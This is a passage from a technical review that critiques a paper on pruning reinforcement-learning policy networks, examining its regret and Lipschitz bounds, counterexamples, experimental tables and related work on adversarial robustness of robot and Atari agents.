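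A network with two weights, v = 3 and w = 0.02, shows how this works. Its output is v × w × s, where the state s is always 1. Pruning w changes the output from 0.06 to 0. The output changes by 3 per unit of w and by at most 0.02 per unit of v, so S is very close to 3, and the estimated change in output, S‖Δθ‖, is very close to the actual change of 0.06. With σ = 0.1, this estimate corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 0.24. Multiplying that distance by α gives an upper bound on the loss of about 4,700R_max, although no loss can exceed 200R_max. Nearly all the slack in this example comes from converting action probabilities into return.

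Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, gives a different limit on the change in output. Second-order pruning removes the weights whose removal is estimated to change a layer's outputs the least. If it changes one layer's weight matrix by δW, the output for state s changes by at most C(s)‖δW‖, where ‖δW‖ is the largest factor by which δW can stretch its input. C(s) depends on the length of s, the sizes of the other layers' weights and the constant offsets in the earlier layers. In the two-weight example, C(s) is 3, so the limit is 0.06, which equals the actual change.

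Shamrai's limit is easier to use before pruning, because an engineer can calculate C(s) from the unpruned network and find the largest weight change that keeps the control error within a chosen tolerance. Path-averaged sensitivity also requires the pruned network and a sample of visited states. But it uses the network's actual sensitivity at those states, whereas C(s) multiplies together the largest possible effect of each layer.

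When pruning affects several layers, Shamrai adds up the limits for each layer, using only the weights from before pruning. But the proof changes one layer at a time, so its later steps depend on how much the already pruned layers can stretch their inputs. Deleting an entry from a matrix can make it stretch some inputs more, so the values from before pruning may be too small.

His analysis covers the control signal but does not bound return. The inequality with α could extend it to return, but would add the same slack as before.

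### The combined bound

Adding the two bounds to the task term gives the result that Pedley and colleagues published:

attacked regret of the pruned policy ≤ clean regret of the unpruned policy + αcS‖Δθ‖ + αcL̃ε

Here L̃ belongs to the pruned network. Only the task term is still an actual return difference, and the other two are limits.

They also state that pruning can lower worst-case return by at most αcS‖Δθ‖. The proof for clean return doesn't carry over directly, because under attack the network receives false observations and the robot may end up in states that it never visits otherwise. Path-averaged sensitivity S covers only accurate observations of states that the unpruned policy visits without an attacker, so the network could be very sensitive to pruning on other inputs without raising S. The combined bound doesn't depend on the claim about worst-case return, because its compression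 term involves only clean return.

### Does the bound prove a trade-off?

As pruning removes more weights from a fixed network, ‖Δθ‖ grows and L̃ shrinks or stays the same. Pedley and colleagues conclude that pruning "simultaneously hurts via performance loss and helps via robustness", and that the best sparsity balances the two effects.

That conclusion concerns upper limits on the losses, which can rise even when the losses themselves stay the same or fall. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, pruning its nonzero incoming weights doesn't change the policy or its clean and worst-case returns. But the pruning makes ‖Δθ‖ positive and reduces the layer's Frobenius norm, so the formula can show a loss from compression and a gain in robustness.

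Proving that robustness must reduce clean return requires a lower bound on the reduction, like the one Lee and colleagues proved for linear control. The pruning paper contains no comparable bound.

The conflict is real at the extreme, because a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every observation and can't balance a robot. This doesn't show that removing 40% of the weights must lower clean return or narrow the gap.

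Even as a guide to the best sparsity, the bound doesn't always have a minimum at a moderate level of pruning. Since α and c multiply both terms, pruning lowers the total only if

S‖Δθ‖ < ε × (decrease in L̃)

Removing small weights often affects the left side of the inequality more than the right. Suppose pruning removes 1,000 weights, each of size 0.01, from a layer with a Frobenius norm of 10. Then ‖Δθ‖ is 0.32, but the layer's norm falls only to 9.995, so L̃ falls by 0.05%. With the Hopper budget of ε = 0.25, the combined bound improves only if L̃ was more than about 2,500 times as large as S. Whether that holds depends on the network. Pedley and colleagues chose their best sparsity levels from measured returns, not from this inequality.

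The actual compression term can also be negative, which the formula can't represent because αcS‖Δθ‖ is never below zero. On Walker2d, one set of pruned agents had an average clean return 1.33 times that of the unpruned agents. If the unpruned return were 3,000, the compression term would be about −1,000. When pruning raises clean return without lowering worst-case return, the pruned policy dominates the unpruned one, so choosing it involves no trade-off between clean return and robustness.

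### Learning between pruning steps

The derivation covers pruning a trained network without adjusting the remaining weights afterward, but the agents in the experiments were pruned during training. They trained without pruning for the first quarter of the run. After that, the algorithm alternated between updating the weights to improve the policy and removing some of them, so the remaining weights could adapt after each removal.

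The identity still holds in this case because it depends only on the final returns, but the compression term now includes the effect of further training as well as that of removing weights. Suppose that pruning a finished policy lowers its clean return from 3,400 to 2,900, and that further training raises it to 3,300. The compression term is then 100, which is a loss of 500 from removing weights less a gain of 400 from further training. The unpruned policy might also have improved with the same extra training. If it had reached 3,600, the pruned policy would be 300 points behind it.

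Pedley and colleagues trained the pruned and unpruned agents for the same length of time, which avoids that last problem. But each compression term is then a difference between separate training runs, so it includes run-to-run variation as well as the effects of pruning on learning. A negative compression term might mean that the removed weights were harmful, that a smaller network was easier to train, or that the pruned agents' runs went better by chance. Pruning the finished unpruned agents without further training would isolate the effect of the missing weights.

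The compression bound can account for retraining if ‖Δθ‖ includes every change in the weights, not just the removals. The bound is then of little use for assessing pruning, because changes to the remaining weights may account for most of ‖Δθ‖. The guarantee that L̃ can't increase also no longer holds, because training can enlarge those weights.

Learning probably also explains why pruning in small steps helps. Pedley and colleagues argue that small steps keep the network's sensitivity from changing sharply, so pruning does less harm. But if the remaining weights stay fixed, removing the same weights in one step or in a hundred produces the same policy with the same return. Applying the bound to each step and adding the results only makes it looser. If each of 100 steps has size x, the sizes add up to 100x, while a single step that removes all the same weights has size 10x, because its size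 is the square root of the summed squares. With similar sensitivities, the step-by-step bound is therefore ten times as large. Small steps can help when the network has time to adapt between them, which the bound doesn't describe.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Attacked regret compares a policy under attack with a different, unattacked policy. A high value may therefore reflect how hard the task is under attack, as well as any fault in the policy.

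The three-state task that Zhang and colleagues constructed, in which the attacker can disguise any state as any other, shows this exactly. If all three starting states are equally likely and the best clean policy, worth 100, is the comparison, the split is:

| Policy | Clean regret | Robustness gap | Attacked regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean policy | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Flip a fair coin | 50 | 0 | 50 |
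| Always stay | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 |

No policy that relies only on its current observation can have an attacked regret below 33.3. The attacker can show the same false state at every step, so a policy that reacts to observations can't have a higher worst-case return than the best policy that ignores them. The best such policy is "always stay", which has the highest average return. So only 16.7 of the coin flip's attacked regret of 50 is avoidable.

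Choosing a more robust comparison policy doesn't fully solve this problem, because Pedley and colleagues always use the comparison policy's clean return, even if that policy was selected for its performance under attack. BARPO on Hopper, for example, has an attacked regret of 2,344 when compared with itself. A fairer measure of avoidable loss would subtract a policy's worst-case return from the best worst-case return any policy can achieve.

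Nobody knows the best possible worst-case return for Hopper. CAR-PPO's measured worst-case return of 1,652 is 312 points higher than BARPO's. If stronger attacks don't lower CAR-PPO's score, at least 312 of BARPO's 2,344 points of attacked regret are avoidable. The other 2,032 may come from the limits of current training methods or from the attack budget, and the split can't separate the two.

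## What the guarantee about pruning proves

Pedley and colleagues proved that setting weights to zero can't raise their upper bound on the robustness gap. The theorem doesn't prove their stronger claim that "pruning never makes the policy less robust", because a policy's actual gap can grow while the bound falls.

### The theorem and its proof

The limit derived earlier is αcL̃ε, where L̃ is the surrogate sensitivity bound. Pruning a finished network does not change α, c or ε, so the theorem is effectively a claim about L̃.

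A policy network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying an activation function. The usual activation functions, tanh and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), never move two inputs further apart. A matrix W scales the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, ‖W‖₂. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant.

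Pedley and colleagues replaced each spectral norm with the smaller of two numbers:

- the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights
- √(‖W‖₁‖W‖∞), where ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute weights and ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum.

Neither number is ever below the spectral norm, so the product over all layers is still a valid limit:

L̃ = ∏ min{‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁‖W‖∞)}

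Either number can be smaller. For the 256×256 identity matrix, the first is 16 and the second is 1. For the single-row matrix (3, 1), the first is 3.16 and the second is 3.46.

Pruning replaces weights with zero, which can't increase a sum of squares or a sum of absolute values. Since neither number can grow, the smaller of the two can't grow, and neither can the product.

The spectral norm lacks this property, so the proof needs a substitute. Pedley and colleagues also say the spectral norm can be difficult to compute, but for small networks it takes little computation. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) estimates it repeatedly during training with power iteration, a standard method, and reports that a single step is fairly accurate.

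For policies that choose from a short list of actions, the paper's c = 1/4 is too small, and the correct value is √2/4, or about 0.354. In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) similarly rejects an earlier published value of 1/4 for the Lipschitz constant of softmax, the function that turns these policies' scores into probabilities. He proves that the constant is exactly 1/2 when the same norm measures both the scores and the probabilities. The constant here is smaller because the paper measures the change in probabilities by total variation distance instead. The mistake doesn't affect the claim about pruning, since c is the same before and after pruning.

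### A smaller bound and a more sensitive policy

A single layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to separate the bound from the policy's actual sensitivity. The unpruned matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and pruning sets the −1 to zero:

| | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Second row | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Surrogate bound L̃ | 2 | 1.732 |
| True sensitivity | 1.414 | 1.618 |

Pruning improves the bound by 13% but increases the largest shift an attacker can cause by 14%. In the unpruned layer, the −1 partly cancels the weight beside it when both inputs rise together, and pruning removes this cancellation. The surrogate doesn't account for the cancellation because it depends only on the sizes of the weights, not their signs.

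The loss of robustness also lowers attacked return. Suppose a robot is already in the right posture, with both of its readings at zero, and earns 1 minus the sum of its squared torques in a one-step task. With accurate readings, both versions of the layer output zero torques and earn 1. An attacker who can change the readings by a total length of 0.5 cuts the unpruned policy's reward to 0.50 and the pruned policy's to 0.35. Random noise in the actions would lower all of these rewards equally. Pruning therefore leaves clean return unchanged but widens the robustness gap from 0.50 to 0.65.

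The effect can be much larger with two layers. Suppose one hidden unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(0.9x), and the output is the first minus the second. For positive x the output is 0.1x, so the network's sensitivity is 0.1. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weight first, which is the 0.9. The output becomes ReLU(x), so the sensitivity rises tenfold to 1, while the surrogate falls from 1.90 to 1.41.

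These examples prove that pruning can reduce robustness, but not that it often does. The best evidence of real harm comes from image classifiers. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) found that networks whose weights are concentrated in a few units or directions are easier to attack. The paper calls the product of layer norms "overly pessimistic" because it assumes that the most sensitive direction of each layer lines up with that of the next.

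Concentration matters because the Frobenius norm measures the total size of a matrix but not how evenly it stretches its inputs. A 256×256 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 16 has a spectral norm of 1 if it stretches every direction equally, and 16 if it responds to only one direction, which is the direction attackers look for. Barsbey and colleagues studied removing whole units and simplifying whole matrices, so their results may not apply to removing single weights. They also cite work in which moderate sparsity improved robustness but extreme sparsity harmed it.

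### How tight the bound is

A loose bound could still be useful if it ruled out large losses. At γ = 0.99, however, α is so large that the guarantee says something only if the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about 1%. With the experiments' c of about 3.99 and the Hopper budget of 0.075, the bound is below the largest possible gap, 200R_max, only if

L̃ < 200 / (19,802 × 3.99 × 0.075) ≈ 0.034

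A policy that insensitive would hardly use its observations. A reading would have to change by three standard deviations to move the mean torques by 0.1, and a shift of 0.1 is no larger than the random noise already in the actions.

The actual requirement is stricter because the proof measures an attack by its Euclidean length, which can reach 0.25 in Hopper, so L̃ must be below about 0.010.

For comparison, L̃ can be estimated for the networks in the experiments, which had two hidden layers of 256 units. Training started from orthogonal weight matrices, whose rows or columns are at right angles. If those rows or columns have length 1, the simplest scale, Hopper's first layer has a Frobenius norm of √11 and its last layer √3. The middle layer has a Frobenius norm of 16, but its row and column sums give a smaller figure of about 13.4. Multiplying √11, 13.4 and √3 gives an L̃ of about 77.

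| Task | Budget per number | Euclidean length | L̃ must be below | Estimated L̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 77 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.012 | 135 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.004 | 135 |

On Hopper, the estimate is more than 7,000 times too large. It depends on the scale of the initial weights, which the paper doesn't give. Many versions of PPO multiply the initial weights by √2 in the hidden layers and by 0.01 in the output layer, which would lower the Hopper estimate to about 1.5. That is still about 150 times too large, and training usually enlarges the weights.

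The surrogate causes only part of the slack. At the simplest scale, every layer has a spectral norm of 1, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is at most 1, while the surrogate gives 77. But even a constant of 1 is nearly 100 times too large for Hopper, and this remaining slack comes from α.

Moderate pruning falls far short of closing the gap. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the smallest 40% of them account for less than 4% of the sum of squared weights. Magnitude pruning at 40% sparsity would lower the Hopper estimate from 77 to about 67. Removing 40% of the weights at random would lower it to roughly 30, but would also change the policy much more.

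According to the pruning paper's introduction, pruning gives "up to 25% higher certified robustness", but the experiments report measured returns under attack, not values of this bound.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) derived a similar guarantee for policies that learn by copying an expert, in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*. They assume rewards between 0 and R_max, which makes α equal to R_max/(1 − γ)², or 10,000R_max at γ = 0.99. No loss can exceed 100R_max at that γ, so their guarantee is also informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than 1%. They note that their product of layer norms is a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant, and that a policy with a large Lipschitz constant isn't necessarily fragile.

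They also give a version for deterministic policies. It assumes that a small change in action changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly, as measured by total variation distance. This assumption fails in a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo. Two slightly different torques usually lead to slightly different states, and the total variation distance between two distributions that each put all their probability on a different state is 1, however close the states are. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the simulated robots on which Wu and colleagues tested deterministic policies.

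### Training and the local bound

Pedley and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their theorem. The first is that training between pruning steps can raise L̃ again. After magnitude pruning at 40% sparsity, growth of just under 2% in the surviving weights would be enough to restore a layer's original Frobenius norm.

They argue that each pruning step still "strictly decreases" L̃ and so works against the growth of the weights, but a step may leave L̃ unchanged. For example, a 3×3 identity matrix contributes a factor of 1 to the product both before and after pruning removes one of its ones. The theorem also compares a network only with a pruned copy of itself, whereas the experiments compare agents from separate training runs.

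The second limit is that the bound can be loose. As an alternative, they offer a local bound on how far an attack of Euclidean length ε can shift the action probabilities in a given state s:

c(‖J(s)‖ε + ½βε²)

The Jacobian J(s) gives the rate of change of each output with respect to each observed number, and ‖J(s)‖ is its spectral norm. The constant β limits how quickly the Jacobian can change between observations. This bound uses the network's actual sensitivity near s, so it can be much tighter than L̃.

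However, Pedley and colleagues point out that pruning can raise the local bound. In the two-by-two example, the Jacobian is the weight matrix and β is zero, so pruning raises the local bound by 14%. The pruning proof works for L̃ only because L̃ leaves out the cancellation between weights that determines the network's actual sensitivity.

The local bound also requires the Jacobian to change smoothly, which rules out ReLU networks. For example, ReLU(x) has a slope of zero at x = −0.01, so estimating the effect of a small attack from that slope gives zero. But an attack of 0.05 moves the input to 0.04 and the output from 0 to 0.04. The agents in the experiments could use either tanh or ReLU, and only tanh satisfies the assumption.

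### Networks built to be insensitive

A designer can choose layers that keep a network's Lipschitz constant below a set limit throughout training, rather than pruning the network and hoping that its sensitivity falls. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested how much this limit lowers clean return.

The most common method is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Each matrix then has a spectral norm of 1, so the product of the norms is also 1. Barbara and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives, including Cayley layers, whose matrices are orthogonal, and Sandwich layers. A Sandwich layer limits the combined effect of two matrices and the activation function between them, so an individual matrix may have a spectral norm above 1.

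The table shows some of their results on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The measured sensitivity is the largest that a search found, so the true Lipschitz constant lies between it and the limit. The last column gives the size of the smallest per-pixel attack that made the agent lose.

| Network | Limit | Measured sensitivity | Clean score | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 0.38 |
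| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 0.63 |

With a limit of 10, the Sandwich network lost 0.6 points of clean score and withstood attacks more than five times as large as the ordinary network could. Spectral normalisation with a limit of 20 produced an agent that lost nearly every point, although its measured sensitivity was about the same as the Sandwich network's. An agent can therefore have low sensitivity and still play well. The poor play came from enforcing low sensitivity through a product of layer norms, which also excludes many networks that are insensitive because their layers partly cancel. L̃ is a looser product of the same kind, so a strict limit on it would probably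 reduce clean return even more.

Some of the loss may come from slow training. Spectrally normalised agents learned much more slowly than ordinary ones, and Barbara and colleagues suspect that the Sandwich agents with a limit of 5 hadn't finished training. The tests also used attacks designed to change the network's output at each step, without accounting for later steps.

Too low a limit can exclude every good policy. In a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, the best policy switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right. A Sandwich network with a limit of 4 had a return of −157, compared with −153 for an ordinary network, but it performed worse with a limit of 3. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues that no single limit suits every region of the observation space, so a global limit can exclude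 the best policy.

Sandwich layers also have an advantage outside policy networks. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses Lipschitz-limited networks to verify regions of states that a controlled system never leaves. For a pendulum, the verified region covered 74% of the state space with Sandwich layers, 61% with orthogonal layers and 60% with spectral normalisation. For a cart with a pole, the coverage was almost equal across the three methods.

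### Certifying the action instead of the return

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) avoids the huge constant α. Its method, SortRL, scores each available action and picks the one with the highest score. The network is designed so that changing each observed number by at most ε changes each score by at most ε. An attack can therefore lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise the runner-up's by at most ε, so the chosen action can't change if its lead is more than 2ε.

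For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.3 guarantee the same action for any budget below 0.1. If every action in an episode has such a guarantee, the attack can't affect the return, however long the episode lasts.

SortRL first trains an ordinary network as a teacher. The new network learns to copy the teacher's actions, while a second term in the loss widens the lead of the chosen action. A weight on the copying term sets the balance between clean return and robustness, and it falls gradually during training. The clean cost on Atari games was very small:

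| Game | Teacher, clean | SortRL, clean | SortRL, attacked at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 43,697 | 40,905 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 | 1,323.8 | 1,317.8 |

The teachers scored close to the minimum under the same attack. Nie and colleagues found small losses of clean return on two simpler control tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander, and suggest that widening the lead makes the network too smooth for these tasks.

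The attacked scores were measured against a ten-step gradient attack, so they don't guarantee the return under other attacks. SortRL guaranteed between 99.7% and 100% of actions at the smaller budget of 1/255, depending on the game. At 99.7%, about three in every 1,000 actions have no guarantee, and an attacker that plans ahead could target them.

This approach doesn't extend to the simulated robots, because torque varies continuously and so has no runner-up action. Almost any change in the observation changes the torque slightly, and a guarantee about return has to account for how that small error affects the robot. Wu and colleagues still limit the sensitivity of robot policies, and accept that this can make a policy copy its expert less accurately. The worst-case loss relative to the expert is then the copying error plus the robustness gap, with the copying error taking the place of clean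 regret. They report that the limit didn't seem to reduce performance much in practice.

Shin and colleagues used spectral normalisation on a 1.8-metre walking humanoid robot to stop its motors from vibrating. It performed about as well as an existing method that penalises abrupt changes in action, and it needed less memory. Spectral normalisation may therefore reduce clean return much less in walking than it did in Pong. They limited the policy's Lipschitz constant to 1 or 0.5. This makes the policy very smooth for a working controller, but the limit is still 50 to 100 times higher than the pruning guarantee would require on Hopper.

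## Measured effects of pruning and network size

The guarantee about pruning limits only an upper bound, so experiments are needed to show whether pruned agents keep more return under attack. Pedley and colleagues tested this on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Most of their pruned agents did better under attack than unpruned ones, but the results varied a lot between training runs. The reported scores also don't cover attackers that learn to plan ahead.

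### The pruning experiments

The agents learned by PPO for 50 million steps. The policy and the critic each had two hidden layers of 256 units. A Hopper policy of this size has 69,120 weights, about 14 times as many as the 64-unit policies common in other experiments. For the first quarter of training, called the burn-in, the algorithm removed no weights. After that, sparsity rose along a cubic curve:

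sparsity = target × [1 − (1 − u)³]

Here u is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed. With a target of 90%, sparsity reaches about 79% halfway through, which leaves the remaining weights plenty of time to adapt.

Pedley and colleagues compared four rules for choosing which weights to remove:

- **Random** pruning picks weights by chance, but takes a larger share from larger layers.
- **Magnitude** pruning removes the smallest weights.
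- **Magnitude-STE** (for "straight-through estimator") also removes the smallest weights, but keeps updating them as though they were still active, so they can return.
- **Saliency** pruning uses gradients to estimate how much the training loss would change without each weight, and removes the weights that matter least.

All four rules pruned both the policy and the critic. Pedley and colleagues averaged returns over five training runs (seeds) and divided the average by the return of the baseline, an unpruned agent trained with SA regularisation. A score of 1.2 therefore means a return 20% higher than the baseline's.

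### Sweet spots

For each rule and task, they reported the sparsity with the highest value of

½ × (clean return / unpruned clean return + attacked return / unpruned attacked return)

and called it the "sweet spot". Because the formula uses ratios, it gives more weight to whichever return is smaller. If the unpruned agent earns 3,000 without an attack and 1,000 with one, a gain of 100 points under attack makes up for a loss of 300 points of clean return.

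Each cell below gives the sweet spot, the clean score and the worst attacked score, in that order. The paper doesn't define "worst", but it probably means the lowest return under any of the four attacks, divided by the same figure for the unpruned agent.

| Rule | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 30%: 1.00 / 1.63 | 70%: 1.33 / 1.09 | 90%: 1.02 / 1.24 |
| Magnitude-STE | 90%: 0.95 / 1.53 | 70%: 0.90 / 0.81 | 50%: 1.01 / 1.47 |
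| Random | 90%: 1.00 / 1.51 | 30%: 1.29 / 1.43 | 85%: 0.90 / 1.62 |
| Saliency | 85%: 1.00 / 1.66 | 30%: 1.20 / 0.94 | 85%: 0.99 / 1.37 |

In seven of the 12 cases, the pruned agents did at least as well as the unpruned ones on clean return and better on worst attacked return. Magnitude pruning achieved this on all three tasks. If the scores are accurate, these agents became more robust without losing clean return.

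Magnitude-STE on Walker2d was the clearest failure. Its clean score, worst attacked score and average score over the attacks were all below 1, so even the best sparsity was worse than no pruning. Saliency pruning also lowered worst attacked return on Walker2d.

Pedley and colleagues' description of their results does not match their table. In the text, they put the peaks at 30–50% sparsity on Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% on HalfCheetah, and write that magnitude pruning consistently finds these ranges. In the table, magnitude pruning peaks at 30% on Hopper, 70% on Walker2d and 90% on HalfCheetah, so only the Hopper peak is in the stated range. They also write that robustness on Walker2d collapses beyond 50% sparsity, but two of the four rules peak at 70% on that task. The caption gives a general range of 30–70%, but half of the 12 sweet spots are above it.

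They describe random pruning as the least reliable rule, but its average score across the attacks was higher than magnitude pruning's on every task: 1.33 against 1.26 on Hopper, 1.37 against 1.24 on Walker2d, and 1.35 against 1.23 on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, random pruning also lost 10% of its clean return.

Random pruning may succeed partly because it uses a standard allocation that spares small layers. At 90% sparsity, a Hopper policy would keep all of its output weights and about 75% of its input weights, but only 6% of those between the hidden layers. A fair comparison would use the same allocation across layers for every pruning rule.

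The Walker2d results also fit poorly with the idea that pruning helps by making the policy less sensitive. Magnitude pruning raised clean return by 33% but worst attacked return by only 9%. Since clean return is the larger of the two, the robustness gap must have widened. The pruned agents walked better but kept only part of that improvement under attack. On Hopper, by contrast, clean return stayed the same while worst attacked return rose by 63%, so the gap narrowed.

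### The worst training runs

An average over five runs can hide a run that failed. Pedley and colleagues therefore also reported the worst run. For each attack, they took the sparsity with the best average return and found the lowest-scoring seed at that sparsity. They then averaged these scores over the attacks:

| Rule | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.92 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
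| Magnitude-STE | 0.83 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Saliency | 0.96 | 0.68 | 1.11 |

They write that these values confirm that the gains "are not driven by lucky seeds", although seven of the 12 are below 1 and only three are above it. The values for magnitude pruning, which they call the most stable rule, never exceed 1.

The meaning of the scores depends on the baseline, which the caption labels "no-prune (0.30)" without explaining the number. It may be the weight on SA regularisation, since 0.3 is one of the three values tested. It is also unclear whether the baseline is the unpruned agents' worst run or their average. If it is their worst run, pruning made the worst run worse in most cases. A score slightly below 1 would be unsurprising if the baseline is their average, because a worst run normally falls below an average, but a score of 0.22 is bad in either case.

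The table's absolute returns imply a baseline return of about 1,900 on HalfCheetah. Andam and colleagues' SA-regularised agents kept about twice that return on the same task in a much harder test. The comparison is rough because the two papers differ in code and training, but pruning may have improved on a weak baseline.

### Picking the best sparsity afterwards

Reporting only the result at the best sparsity makes pruning look better than it is. If pruning had no effect and the true score was 1 at every sparsity, the measured averages would still vary by chance, and the highest would probably be above 1. If each average had a standard error of 0.1, the highest of seven independent averages would be about 1.14.

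The two results tables include seven sparsity levels, so the sweet spot was chosen from at least seven. Magnitude pruning's sweet-spot scores, computed from the average over the attacks, were about 1.13 on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 1.29 on Walker2d. If the standard error were 0.1, chance alone could produce the Hopper and HalfCheetah scores. The true standard error may be smaller, and results at neighbouring levels may be correlated. Either would reduce the bias from picking the best level.

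The worst-run table has a further bias because it picks a separate sparsity for each attack, while an engineer has to choose one before knowing which attack will come. The preferred sparsity also changed between the two tables, from 70% to 30% for magnitude pruning on Walker2d and from 90% to 30% for random pruning on Hopper. Such large shifts suggest that the scores vary little with sparsity, or that noise determines which level scores highest.

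The usual remedy is to choose the sparsity using one set of training runs and evaluate it on new ones. More unpruned runs would also help. Every score is divided by the same unpruned baseline, so one or two bad baseline runs would raise all the scores.

### Attacks, regularisation and small pruning steps

The reported attacks are random noise, the critic-guided attack, MAD and RS. On Hopper, pruning helped most against MAD and RS, adding several hundred points at 40–60% sparsity. Gains against the critic-guided attack were smaller and less consistent. Pedley and colleagues' explanation is that pruning protects against broad disturbances but leaves weaknesses to specific inputs. A simpler possible explanation is that the critic-guided attack itself changed with sparsity, because it searches with the agent's own critic, which they also pruned.

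The paper gives no scores against SA-RL or PA-AD, although its appendix lists settings and computing time for training adversarial policies. SA-RL was often the most damaging attack on Andam's robust agents, so testing against it could lower some of the pruning scores considerably. It could also lower the baseline score, and there is no way to predict which would fall further.

Pedley and colleagues also pruned Hopper agents without SA regularisation, and found that pruning improved attacked return with or without it. Adding SA regularisation to pruning helped somewhat under random noise and RS but made almost no difference to clean return or to return under the critic-guided attack. At least on this task, pruning therefore improves attacked return beyond what SA regularisation achieves alone, but the combined benefit is not simply the sum of the two.

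They also recommend "micro-pruning", removing weights in many small steps. In their tests, pruning every 10 to 20 steps gave smoother and more reliable results than pruning at every step. This fits poorly with their theory, which favours the smallest steps. They attribute the extra variability from pruning at every step to gradient noise.

All of these intervals are very short compared with the full training run, which makes about 312,500 gradient updates with the published settings. If a "step" is one update and pruning continues to the end of training, pruning every 20 steps to a final sparsity of 90% removes about five weights at a time from a Hopper policy. The comparison therefore tests different kinds of gradual pruning against each other, not against one large cut.

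### Size and sparsity without an attacker

Pruning can raise clean return because large networks are often hard to train by reinforcement learning. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, trained Atari agents with networks of different widths. As width increased, scores fell for unpruned networks but rose for networks pruned to 95% sparsity. The best pruned agents beat the original unpruned design by 50% to 60%.

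The benefit was less general on simulated robots. With the soft actor-critic (SAC) learning algorithm, pruning helped on Walker2d and Ant but made no real difference on three other tasks. Results with PPO were similar. The gain on Walker2d is consistent with the higher clean return of Pedley's pruned agents on that task.

Pruning also kept the Atari networks' weights smaller and left fewer units inactive. Smaller weights would lower the surrogate sensitivity bound, but they don't fully explain the higher scores. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues shrank the weights of unpruned networks directly, those networks still scored lower than the pruned ones.

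A network's size affects how much pruning it tolerates. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) removed random weights before training and never restored them. On four difficult control tasks, a network with 4.5 million parameters performed slightly better at low sparsity but much worse at high sparsity. One with 109 million parameters kept improving as sparsity rose towards 90%, with returns up to 40% higher than without pruning. Pedley's policies are far smaller than both networks, but Hopper needs much less capacity than the running dog and humanoid in these tests.

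*The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Graesser, Evci and colleagues, 2022) compared sparse networks with narrow, dense ones that had about as many weights, to separate the effect of sparsity from that of size. The sparse networks nearly always achieved higher returns. They could often lose 80% to 90% of their weights with little loss of return, although the differences were less clear with PPO, whose results vary more between runs. With SAC, the policy was much easier to shrink than the critic. Cutting the policy to 10% of the total weights rarely lowered return, but giving the critic only 10% to 20% lowered it noticeably.

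That result affects how to interpret the pruning experiments that measured return under attack. Pedley and colleagues pruned both the policy and the critic, so a change in return could come from a less sensitive policy or from a critic that gave the policy a better or worse training signal.

Graesser and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a robustness test that controls for size. They added random noise to the screen images given to trained Atari agents with similar clean scores. Smaller networks were generally more robust to strong noise than larger ones, and sparse networks were more robust on average than dense ones. At 10% of the usual weight count, agents trained with one sparse method beat dense agents of equal size in every game tested. At 50%, which type did better varied by game. The differences were small under weak noise.

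These results suggest that sparsity and small size have separate effects, although random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker.

Pruning can also make a policy less robust while leaving its ordinary performance almost unchanged. *SPAR* (2026) pruned a large model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, then used reinforcement learning to recover the lost performance. One pruned version nearly matched the original on standard tasks, but when the testers changed conditions such as the lighting, camera angle and starting position, it succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the original. The smallest version was 27.6 percentage points behind the original. The testers did not choose these changes to fool the robot, so they aren't observation attacks.

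### Evidence from image classifiers

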